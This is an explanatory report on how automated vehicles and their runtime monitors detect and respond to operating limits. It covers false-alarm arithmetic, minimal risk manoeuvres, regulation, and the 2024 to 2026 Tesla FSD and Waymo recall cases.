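The lidar monitor's false alarms make it unsuitable as the only trigger for stopping a vehicle, and Yatbaz and colleagues recommend combining it with other evidence. Looking back over several frames only slightly raised the probability that a bad frame scored higher than a good one, from 0.686 to 0.704.

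The robot-arm figures look much better, but the alarms usually came after the last point at which carrying on would probably have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found this by rerunning the simulator from saved moments 128,340 times. They also found a flaw in the usual way of scoring such monitors. Every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a monitor that only counted elapsed time could separate failures from successes perfectly. Thresholds also did not transfer well. Another of their monitors had a target of 5% false alarms but produced 26.5% in new tests.

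The last-resort brake missed 8,387 of 34,663 avoidable crossing collisions. When it did act, a vehicle travelling at 36 km/h would have been 3.5 metres from impact. Earlier alarms are possible in some settings. *Dual Stress* (2026) replays 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, which prevents 82 of them. The researchers had not yet compared this with braking at times without an alarm, so some of the benefit may come from braking at all rather than from the monitor's timing.

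### Why most alarms can be false

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its false alarm rate is low, because a vehicle is rarely beyond its limits. Suppose a van drives for 100,000 minutes and is beyond a limit in 100 of them. Its monitor detects 95% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others, which makes 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
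|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the limit | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Within the limit | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of time beyond the limit. To make half the alarms real in this example, the maker would have to reduce *f* from 1% to about 0.095% without losing any detections.

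A van that drives 3,000 hours a year would have about 1,800 false alarms. Stopping for each one would soon make it a hazard to the traffic behind it, while ignoring them would make the monitor useless. If two such monitors made independent errors, requiring them to agree would cut the false alarms to ten, but the van would miss about ten of the 100 minutes instead of five.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate a break-even rate for stopping a robot and starting its task again:

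break-even false-alarm rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*d* × time cost saved per detected failure ÷ extra cost of a false alarm]

Here *p* is the share of runs that fail. For the first control model, 13.7% of runs failed and the break-even false-alarm rate was 1.01%, while the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Counting only time and restarts, acting on its alarms was therefore worse than never intervening. The result would be different if each failure could injure someone. But the factor *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) would remain, so the better the van drives, the lower the false-alarm rate must be for the monitor to be worth using.

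*BATON* (2026) uses real driving to test models that predict, up to three seconds ahead, when control will pass between a driver and the car's automation. When allowed one false alarm per hour of driving, the models predicted between 0% and 28% of these handovers, depending on the task and the model.

For limits that nobody has identified, *d*, *f* and *p* are all unknown.

### Detection across a fleet

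Engineers can detect some limits only by combining data from many vehicles. UL 4600 requires makers to use safety performance indicators, which are measurements for checking whether the safety case remains true once the vehicles are on the road. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives two examples. Collisions are a lagging indicator, because the harm has already occurred, while pedestrians missed by one sensor channel are a leading indicator, because another channel may still have detected them. Measuring passenger comfort may be useful to the company, but it doesn't qualify as a safety performance indicator.

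In slides on automated vehicle safety, Koopman (2021) lists other indicators, including how often vehicles enter the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how long they follow too closely, and how often several sensors fail together. The rate of joint sensor failures tests the assumption, used in the camera and lidar calculation, that the sensors fail independently. If the safety case assumes that both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 times and the fleet's records show once in 500, the safety case needs revision even if nobody has been hurt.

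Suppose the van's safety case allows one entry into a pedestrian's buffer zone per 1,000 hours. A single van drives 250 hours a month, so even if the claim is true, it has a 22% chance of at least one entry, and one entry is therefore little evidence against the claim. A fleet of 100 vans should have about 25 entries in the month. If it has 60, chance is not a plausible explanation, and engineers can study the recordings. They might find that 35 of the 60 involved people in yellow, a pattern they could not have found in any single van's data.

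The maker can then retrain the software and update the whole fleet. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes sending such updates over the air before losses occur. Koopman and Widen value the requirement because a maker may still be quite uncertain about safety at launch and needs a process for finding what it missed.

Fleet data cannot reveal a missed detection that left no record. If the camera and the lidar both fail to detect a worker and the van passes at a safe distance, no indicator changes. The method also needs repeated encounters, so it finds common gaps, such as yellow clothing, much sooner than the rare hazards in the heavy tail. Patterns that engineers find at the end of the month come too late to help a van that met the worker at the start.

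## What a system should do when it reaches a limit

Even if the van had detected the cloudburst at once, it would still have had to decide what to do. Its six main options are listed here in order of how much they disturb other people, from least to most.

| Response | When it suits the van | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the trip | It is already raining hard at the depot | No use against rain that starts later |
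| Slow down | Thin fog shortens the cameras' range | No use if the van cannot detect the hazard at any speed |
| Take another route | Police have closed the street ahead | The other streets may be just as wet |
| Ask a remote operator | The signs at some roadworks contradict each other | Takes time and needs a working data link |
| Pull over | The rain passes the limit | Needs a free space and enough working sensors to reach it |
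| Stop in the lane | The steering fails | Blocks the road, and the driver behind may not stop in time |

Refusing a trip is the easiest response to get right, because the van is parked and has no deadline. Slowing down is sometimes not enough. Waymo's robotaxis have slowed for a flooded road and then driven into the water, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Asking a remote operator is never enough by itself, because the van has to do something while it waits for the answer.

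### The time budget

The milder responses need early warning. Suppose the maker builds a motorway version of the van, which travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), brakes at 6 m/s² and takes one second to detect an obstacle and decide to brake. To stop, it needs

30 × 1 + 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 30 + 75 = 105 metres

Now fog cuts the range of its sensors to 80 metres. If a stationary lorry appears at that distance, the van uses 30 metres before it starts to brake, and hits the lorry at about 62 km/h. No response that begins when the lorry appears can prevent this by braking alone. The van had to slow down beforehand, to a speed *v* at which it could stop within 80 metres:

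*v* + *v*² ÷ 12 = 80, so *v* ≈ 25.6 m/s, or 92 km/h

Slowing from 30 m/s to 25.6 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 2.2 seconds and 61 metres. The van therefore has to detect that its view is shrinking while it can still see well beyond 80 metres.

If the van took two seconds to detect and decide, its highest safe speed in the fog would fall to 21.2 m/s. Losing a third of its braking power would lower it almost as much, to 21.6 m/s. A remote operator would be far too slow to help at these speeds.

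*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, already requires this calculation. It distinguishes the top speed in ideal conditions from a "maximum operational speed", which the system must set according to what its sensors and surroundings currently allow. The system must also continuously check its own detection range. The car therefore polices its current limit as well as its designed one.

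### Stopping, and why a stop may not be safe

When the van can't continue, it has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, as quoted by Brettin and colleagues, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. The vehicle reaches it by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from Britain's standards body, BSI, uses a slightly wider definition, in which the stop should reduce the risk of "a collision or other loss". Stopping across the entrance to a fire station may satisfy the SAE wording, but it is harder to defend under BSI's because delaying fire engines could cause other losses.

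"Minimal" risk is relative to the options the vehicle has. Following an earlier taxonomy, Brettin and colleagues distinguish it from a safe state, which poses no unreasonable risk. The least risky stop available may still be unreasonably risky. If the van's steering fails just over the brow of a hill, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, even though a lorry may hit it.

Brettin and colleagues also object to calling every automatic stop a minimal risk manoeuvre. A vehicle that brakes without analysing its surroundings might stop somewhere harmless, but only by chance. To minimise risk, it has to compare the places it could stop and the ways of reaching them.

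Several of the same researchers concluded in an earlier study that braking in a straight line can be an unsafe fallback. They simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in its lane while another vehicle follows. They varied how hard the first vehicle braked and how quickly the second driver reacted. Even when the first vehicle braked as gently as a human driver would, the probability of a rear-end collision was high.

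In an invented example, the van and a car behind it are both travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), 14 metres apart. The van brakes at 4 m/s². The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then also brakes at 4 m/s². By then the car is travelling 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) faster than the van, and it hits the van at that relative speed. If the van had braked at 2 m/s² and the driver behind had still braked at 4 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, the car would have stayed at least 9.5 metres away. But the van would have needed 49 metres to stop instead of 24.5, and it may not have a clear view that far ahead. The crash would still be a loss even if the law blamed the driver behind for following too closely.

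Where to stop depends partly on how long the van will stay there. Suppose a camera fails on a street with no room at the kerb. Driving on to a side street has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, while standing in the lane has a 1 in a million chance for each minute. If a remote operator can clear the fault in three minutes, stopping in the lane is safer. If a recovery truck will take 40 minutes, the side street is safer. The two risks are equal at ten minutes, so the van needs to estimate how long it will wait, as well as having a view of the road.

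Different faults call for different kinds of stop. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to handle the different ways a system can degrade. The van might first try to return to the depot, then to reach a parking place, then the kerb, and stop in the lane only if it can do none of these. The paper also treats these stops as a way to keep a vehicle inside its ODD, so that a safety case limited to the ODD remains valid. That works if the van starts the manoeuvre in time. If the cloudburst has already overtaken it, the manoeuvre takes place outside the ODD, and the safety case has to cover that too.

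### A simple controller in reserve

The van's main driving software relies on machine learning, and nobody can verify it completely. Runtime assurance limits how much engineers have to verify. They add a much simpler backup controller, which might only be able to brake, and a runtime monitor that switches to it when the main software is about to put the van in danger. If the monitor and the backup work, the main software can make a bad decision without causing a crash.

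Switching to the backup works only if it happens early enough. Suppose the van is travelling at 10 m/s on a wet road where the backup can brake at 4 m/s². Braking takes 12.5 metres. If checking and switching take 0.4 seconds, the van travels another 4 metres first, so the monitor must act by the time an obstacle is 16.5 metres away. If it waited until 12.5 metres, the van would hit the obstacle at about 20 km/h.

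In general, the monitor should allow an action by the main software only if the backup could still bring the van to safety afterwards. The states from which the backup can do this form what control theory calls an invariant set. The backup supplies the action that keeps the van inside the set, and the monitor blocks any action by the main software that would take the van outside it.

A monitor may also switch back and forth between stopping and resuming when conditions hover around a limit. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a system limited to a network delay of 250 milliseconds or a humidity of 90%. The usual remedy is to use different thresholds for stopping and resuming. For example, the van could pull over when the rain reaches 10 mm per hour and set off again only after ten minutes below 7 mm per hour.

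The hardest design choice is how much the backup controller should be able to do. One that only brakes is easy to verify, but it leaves the vehicle stopped in its lane. One that pulls over has to find the kerb, check for cyclists and judge whether the space is long enough, so it needs much of the perception that made the main software hard to verify.

Engineers also disagree about whether the backup should be separate from the main driving system. Brettin and colleagues, who propose a dedicated system for stopping, think its narrow task could make it easier to develop. The international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, ISO 23793-1, treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system itself. Sharing one system saves equipment and lets the manoeuvre use all the information the main software has. But if that software is wrong about where the road is, the manoeuvre may be wrong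 too. We think the case for separation is stronger, at least for the last stop in the hierarchy, because that stop matters most when the main software has failed.

A separate backup cannot help if the monitor never switches to it, as might happen with the worker in yellow.

### When stopping does harm

When many vehicles handle their limits by stopping, they can get in the way of emergency crews, as happened in San Francisco. Koopman and Widen cite an early count of 55 reports of robotaxis obstructing these crews, which later rose to the 74 mentioned earlier. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had harmed a person, but they delayed crews on their way to emergencies and distracted people with more urgent things to do.

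In August 2023, a line of robotaxis from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, came to a standstill in the city's North Beach district. The explanation given was that a concert on another street had overloaded the mobile phone network. Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if an earthquake cut communications or the power to traffic lights. Widespread power cuts in San Francisco partly answered their question in December 2025. According to IBTimes UK, Waymo's robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock.

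Stops are worse when they share a cause, even if the average number stays the same. If each vehicle in a fleet of 500 stops in its lane once per 1,000 hours, and the stops are independent, the city has to deal with one every two hours on average. If a network failure causes all the stops, the average is the same, but all 500 vehicles stop at once every 1,000 hours. Koopman and Widen's definition of risk covers this difference because it includes patterns of losses.

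Pulling over can also be the wrong response. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. Its software lost track of her, and the car drove toward the side of the road, dragging her underneath and leaving her pinned beneath its rear. Cruise tried to portray this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen reply that a vehicle should not move after hitting someone until it has established where that person is.

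A hierarchy that always ranks stopping at the kerb above stopping in the lane would have led to the same action the robotaxi took. Clearing the lane normally reduces the chance of a second crash, but here the better response was to stay still, even though the car would have blocked traffic.

| Incident | How stopping could reduce crash risk | Constraint it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in the way of fire crews | A stationary car hits nobody | Do not delay emergency vehicles |
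| Standstill after the network overload | Cars do not continue without remote support | Do not block a street with several vehicles at once |
| Waymo vehicles in the power cut | Cars do not enter junctions they cannot interpret | Keep traffic moving when signals fail |
| Cruise dragging | Leaving the lane avoids a second collision | Do not move until the injured person's position is known |

The definitions of safety differ most clearly on the first three incidents. Under ISO 26262, none of them counts as harm unless somebody is hurt, and the stationary robotaxi would probably look safer in a comparison of crash rates. A safety claim limited to an ODD might not cover the power cut if the ODD required working traffic lights. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, a constraint can forbid blocking the street regardless of crash rates.

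The dragging does less to separate the constraint and acceptable-risk definitions of safety, because it caused a severe physical injury that would be unacceptable under any reasonable version of acceptable risk. A constraint would still have had one practical advantage. An engineer could have tested "do not move until you know where the person is" before launch, while such a rare sequence of events would hardly have affected an average injury rate.

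Constraints on stopping can conflict. In a narrow street during a cloudburst, the van cannot obey both "do not block the lane" and "do not drive in rain beyond your limit". The maker could reduce these conflicts before the trip by using only streets with somewhere to pull in every 200 metres, or by limiting how many of its vans are in one street at once. Where a conflict remains, the regulator could limit how long a van may stand in a lane before somebody moves it.

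### Legal duties at the edge of the ODD

UN Regulation 157 applies to systems that drive a car with somebody in the driver's seat. They may drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The system issues a "transition demand", asking the driver to take over, at a planned event such as the car's motorway exit or an unplanned one such as bad weather, roadworks or missing lane markings. If the driver doesn't take over, the system must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, stopping the car in a place such as the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in.

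The EU rules for fully automated vehicles cannot rely on a driver, so they place the whole duty on the system. In its 2022 regulation, the European Commission requires the system to do four things:

1. Recognise the limits of its ODD, including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road.
2. Anticipate when it is about to leave the ODD.
3. Detect and respond when a condition no longer holds.
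4. On reaching the boundary, perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and warn the operator if there is one.

The vehicle must stop "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road, and aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless there is a severe failure. It may leave only after an operator or its own checks confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. An operator may ask it to move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h.

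Under these rules, the van that drove on through the cloudburst failed because it neither detected the rain nor stopped. The duty to anticipate also lets a maker use milder responses than stopping, since a van that slows or turns back before it reaches the limit does not have to stop.

The EU rules do not entirely settle where a vehicle should stop, or for whom the place should be safest. A separate provision requires the system to adapt to traffic, for example by avoiding disruption to its flow, which could be a reason not to block a fire engine. After the Cruise case, it is worrying that a vehicle involved in an accident must aim to stop and then aim to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. On its own, this rule could allow a robotaxi to halt and then pull over with someone underneath. The rules also give the highest priority to protecting human life, which should forbid this, but an explicit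 duty to locate anyone the vehicle has hit would be clearer.

The European Commission's 2026 amendment sensibly allows for false alarms in automated valet parking. If a temporary positioning error makes a car appear to have left its ODD, and the car then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue without stopping. Recognised damage or misuse, however, requires a direct transfer to a minimal risk condition.

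The newest UN rules, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, use the term "mitigated risk condition". The change is apt because a vehicle can mitigate a risk without making it as small as possible. The rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over from features that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software company AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle using the first kind must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if nobody is available or the person fails to respond.

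Where the vehicle should stop is less definite. According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the requirements set out when a vehicle needs to reach this condition, but not how it should get there or what the final state should be. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and the examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. In April 2026, SAE proposed wording that would require both kinds of feature to aim for a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving the ODD.

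SAE also identified a gap in the reporting rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises its reasoning: the draft required manufacturers to report a failure to reach the condition, but not conflicts with other road users on the way there or a stop in an unsafe place, which it did not define. If that approach stands, this type of report would not cover a robotaxi that reaches the condition but parks in front of a fire engine. Regulators who want to know how often stops do harm would have to collect the information another way.

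Flexible rules have some advantages. A fixed list of stopping places could force a vehicle to cross three lanes of traffic to reach a hard shoulder when staying where it is would be better. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) says the drafters relied more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. It also notes that the last amendments before adoption changed the fallback requirements. Much now depends on how authorities interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA Workshop on ADS Implementation Kick-off Meeting* describes a new UN workshop for exchanging interpretations, which held its first session in October.

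A mandatory Chinese standard published on 30 July 2026 is more specific. If the person on standby in a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the system must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes during it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so a car that can only brake in its own lane would not comply. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

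### When the remote link fails

Remote operators can help in two ways. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice while its own software continues to drive. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over the data link. The link may fail just where the vehicle cannot manage alone, as in the earlier roadworks example, although companies often present either kind of help as the answer to such situations.

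Adding more network connections reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the link depends on phone masts and on how many other people are using the network, and the vehicle's maker controls neither. An older proposal is for the remote driver to keep a corridor clear ahead, so that the vehicle can stop within it if the connection drops. At 10 m/s, with half a second to detect the loss and braking at 4 m/s², the corridor would have to be 17.5 metres long. It protects people in front of the vehicle, but the driver behind is still in danger.

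German law only partly settles what a vehicle should do at a limit. The Road Traffic Act, as Brettin and colleagues translate it, requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a state that minimises risk when it reaches a system limit or the edge of its operating range, or when a fault impairs its driving. They note that this probably means stopping, rather than continuing with a remote operator's help. A separate ordinance of July 2025 permits remotely driven vehicles and requires them to have a minimal risk manoeuvre, but does not specify its design in detail.

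Brettin and colleagues' proposal ties the domain of remote driving to the stops the vehicle can make without a connection. In their example, the automation can drive in dry weather on a motorway with an 80 km/h limit. In rain, a remote driver takes over, and the vehicle can still bring itself to an adequate stop if the connection fails. Neither arrangement covers snow, so an authority might permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter. If it did snow in summer, the automation could still stop the vehicle as the snow began.

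A company would then have to show what its vehicle does when the connection fails, instead of showing that the connection almost never fails, which would be very difficult. If the connection worsens but the remote driver keeps control, the vehicle could still respond more mildly, such as by slowing down. Brettin and colleagues allow exceptions, such as using a remotely driven vehicle to rescue people from a disaster, where leaving the permitted domain may prevent more harm than it risks.

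They acknowledge that the proposal has a drawback. A vehicle that can stop itself safely with nobody to take over is already a Level 4 system, even if it does nothing else, and companies often turn to remote driving to avoid building one. For the delivery van, a remote driver could extend the service into heavier rain only if the maker first built a van that could find the kerb in that rain on its own.

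It also covers only one vehicle at a time. When a phone network fails across a district, the vans there may fill the streets even if each performs its manoeuvre correctly. If the district has 20 free kerbside spaces and 100 vans lose their link in the same minute, at least 80 will have to stop somewhere else.

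## What robotaxi and driver-assistance failures show

Between 2024 and November 2026, American regulators dealt with vehicles that had driven past three kinds of limit: poor visibility, deep water and closed freeway lanes. A vehicle may go past a limit because it fails to detect it, because it detects it but responds badly, or because its maker defined the limit poorly and left conditions the vehicle cannot handle inside its operational design domain (ODD). Tesla's vehicles mainly failed to detect glare and fog, and Waymo's detected floods but responded badly. Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes for a mixture of all three reasons.

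### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system despite its name, so a person in the driver's seat has to supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. With this change it introduced a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver.

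The regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into this monitor in October 2024, after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that six additional crashes are under review.

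The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later and started work on an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It would probably not have changed the other six.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA has to complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

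The regulator then sent Tesla 24 detailed requests on 2 July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) includes a request to describe the reduced-visibility conditions that the system "cannot recognize". Tesla can list only the blind spots it has found, but even a partial list would be useful. If Tesla knows that the monitor misses thin dust against a low sun, for example, only the driver can police that limit, and somebody should tell the driver so.

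NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring its view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. A specification for self-policing needs limits on times like these. NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A gentler alert is less annoying when it is false, but a driver who is looking away is more likely to miss it. The agency also requested counts of the monitor's correct and false alarms, and any trade-offs Tesla had seen when it reduced false braking.

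Some of the requests were about how Tesla defines the limit. NHTSA listed 15 public statements, including one by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asked whether each matched what the system had demonstrated. If that statement described the ODD, the ODD would include fog, and a crash in fog would count against the safety claim even on the narrowest definition.

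Self-policing is easier with a human supervisor, so Tesla's system failed at the easier version of the task in these crashes. The Tesla has to warn its driver, but it doesn't have to find somewhere to stop, and the driver may notice the fog without any warning. A driverless van has nobody on board to notice the fog if its monitor fails.

However, a system that relies on a supervisor to brake has to detect hazards from farther away. The motorway van needed 105 metres to stop from 30 m/s. If it could only warn a driver, who took two more seconds to look up and brake, it would need 165 metres. The crashes also don't show that driverless cars would fail in the same way. Waymo's cars carry radar and lidar as well as cameras, and their makers cannot count on a driver to notice what the software misses.

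Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still treated the inquiry as open. It also described a crash on 13 October in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on, so the software may have played no part in the crash.

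### Waymo and standing water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

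The car had detected the hazard, so the failure was in its response. Slowing down helps in fog, but a car that slows down can still drive into water that is too deep for it.

Waymo gave no cause in its filing, but the car may have been unable to tell how deep the water was. Most standing water on roads is harmless, and a car that stopped for every large puddle on a fast road would eventually be hit from behind. Slowing down may have been a compromise between stopping and driving on, but it doesn't make a flooded road safe to cross, and it is unnecessary if the water is only a puddle.

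The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow what it calls the "approved scope of operation", excluding more of the times and places where a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

Under the interim remedy, the company polices the limit for the car, as a dispatcher could for the delivery van. This depends on predicting where water will collect. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, which SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) attributed to extreme weather and to Waymos driving into flooded areas. The April limits had evidently not kept every car out of the water, so Waymo extended the exclusion from risky roads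 to whole cities.

The interim remedy also shows how a maker can change the scope of a safety claim without changing the vehicle. Before 20 April, Waymo's approved scope included more of the roads and weather in which a car might meet a flood. Afterwards, a safety claim limited to the new scope might not have covered the same car driving into the same water. Waymo still reported the behaviour as a defect and promised a further fix, but a less careful company could have narrowed the scope and done nothing more.

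### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeways to passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. The works were planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have marked the zones as closed on its maps. The company had failed to define this limit on where its cars could drive, and the cars also failed to detect it. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures.

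On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered active construction areas. Waymo gave two causes, which may have overlapped. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. For instance, a car might treat the closed lane as free space to get away from a slow lorry.

The second cause is a failure to respond, which resembles what can go wrong when software minimises a total instead of meeting constraints. Software that weighs a row of cones against every other hazard will sometimes cross it. Treating the row as a constraint prevents this, but the car may then be unable to cross into an empty lane when that is the safest way to avoid a crash. In response, Waymo ranked construction zones higher relative to other hazards and made its cars slow down when they detect that they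 may be in one.

In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger during one such incident, recalls seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance as the car sped up. SFist reports that a second video he posted showed a remote operator taking over before the incident began, so the software may not have been in sole control.

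Waymo paused freeway service and filed a recall report covering 3,871 vehicles, which NHTSA received on 17 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. The filing gives 25 June as the date of the first return to freeways, while Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* puts the gradual return in late July.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. From 1 October, 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On 5 November, three drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day Waymo changed its operating limits again to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, another three cars drove through a coned-off area, so the new limits still let cars reach closures they could not handle.

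According to Clubic, Philip Koopman told The Verge that Waymo has had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. He thinks such software can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. A human driver understands that a row of cones means "keep out", even where the gaps are wide enough for a car, but the software may not. The yellow tape around an emergency scene poses the same problem.

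At higher speeds, the mistake is more dangerous and remote help is less useful. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car's braking distance at 100 km/h is more than six times what it is at 40 km/h. Andrew Hawkins, The Verge's transport editor, pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delay becomes a serious problem when a car needs a remote operator's help at 70 mph. At that speed, the car travels about 310 metres in ten seconds. Part of Waymo's June remedy was to make more remote assistance possible once a car had entered a construction zone. This may help the car get out, but it doesn't prevent the car from entering.

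### California's freeway ban

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It said they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the department stressed that the new incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections following incidents in May.

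The department also cited an event on 6 November that did not involve construction. Highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that somebody could clear debris, a routine manoeuvre called a traffic break. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and officers swerving into the gap to block it. The car then moved back into line. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo's staff before or after the event.

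New state rules allow for this kind of partial ban. The California DMV announced their approval on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the department can impose targeted restrictions when public safety requires them, including limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather. It can therefore change a vehicle's permitted environment, much as Waymo did for itself after the flood. In November the department added the freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit and left the rest of the service running.

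Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes the rules as stricter for all makers of automated vehicles on permits, safety cases, reporting and enforcement. Makers must report more about system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles driven. If a car passes smoothly between two cones and hits nothing, the event would not fit neatly into any of these categories unless the regulator counts it as a system failure.

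To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Until then, it may still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo's account is more favourable. According to the Associated Press (Kelety, 2026), the company says that the encounters on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo also says that it is working with state officials to resume freeway driving. It has suspended freeway service in its other markets too, which the order did not require. In May it said that its vehicles safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Engadget adds that Waymo regards this kind of recall as notice that it intends to fix its software, which does not necessarily require taking any cars off the road.

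On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers the closed lanes, and *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that the company was still working on the remedy. The other concerns junctions where police officers or others direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of them. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the company's whole driverless fleet.

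### Who enforced the limit

| Case | What failed | Who enforced the limit in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla in poor visibility, nine crashes | Detection | Nobody in time |
| Waymo in the San Antonio flood | Response | Nobody that day; Waymo afterwards, with weather and map limits |
| Waymo in freeway works, April and May | Detection, response and definition | Waymo, by restricting freeway driving |
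| Waymo at the traffic break, 6 November | Detection or response | Police officers, with their patrol cars |
| Waymo in freeway works, October and November | Detection and definition | California's DMV in the state, and Waymo elsewhere |

Most of this enforcement came after the event. Only the police stopped a car as it was crossing the limit, which was possible because it was moving slowly beside several patrol cars. A road worker behind a row of cones could not stop a car at freeway speed this way.

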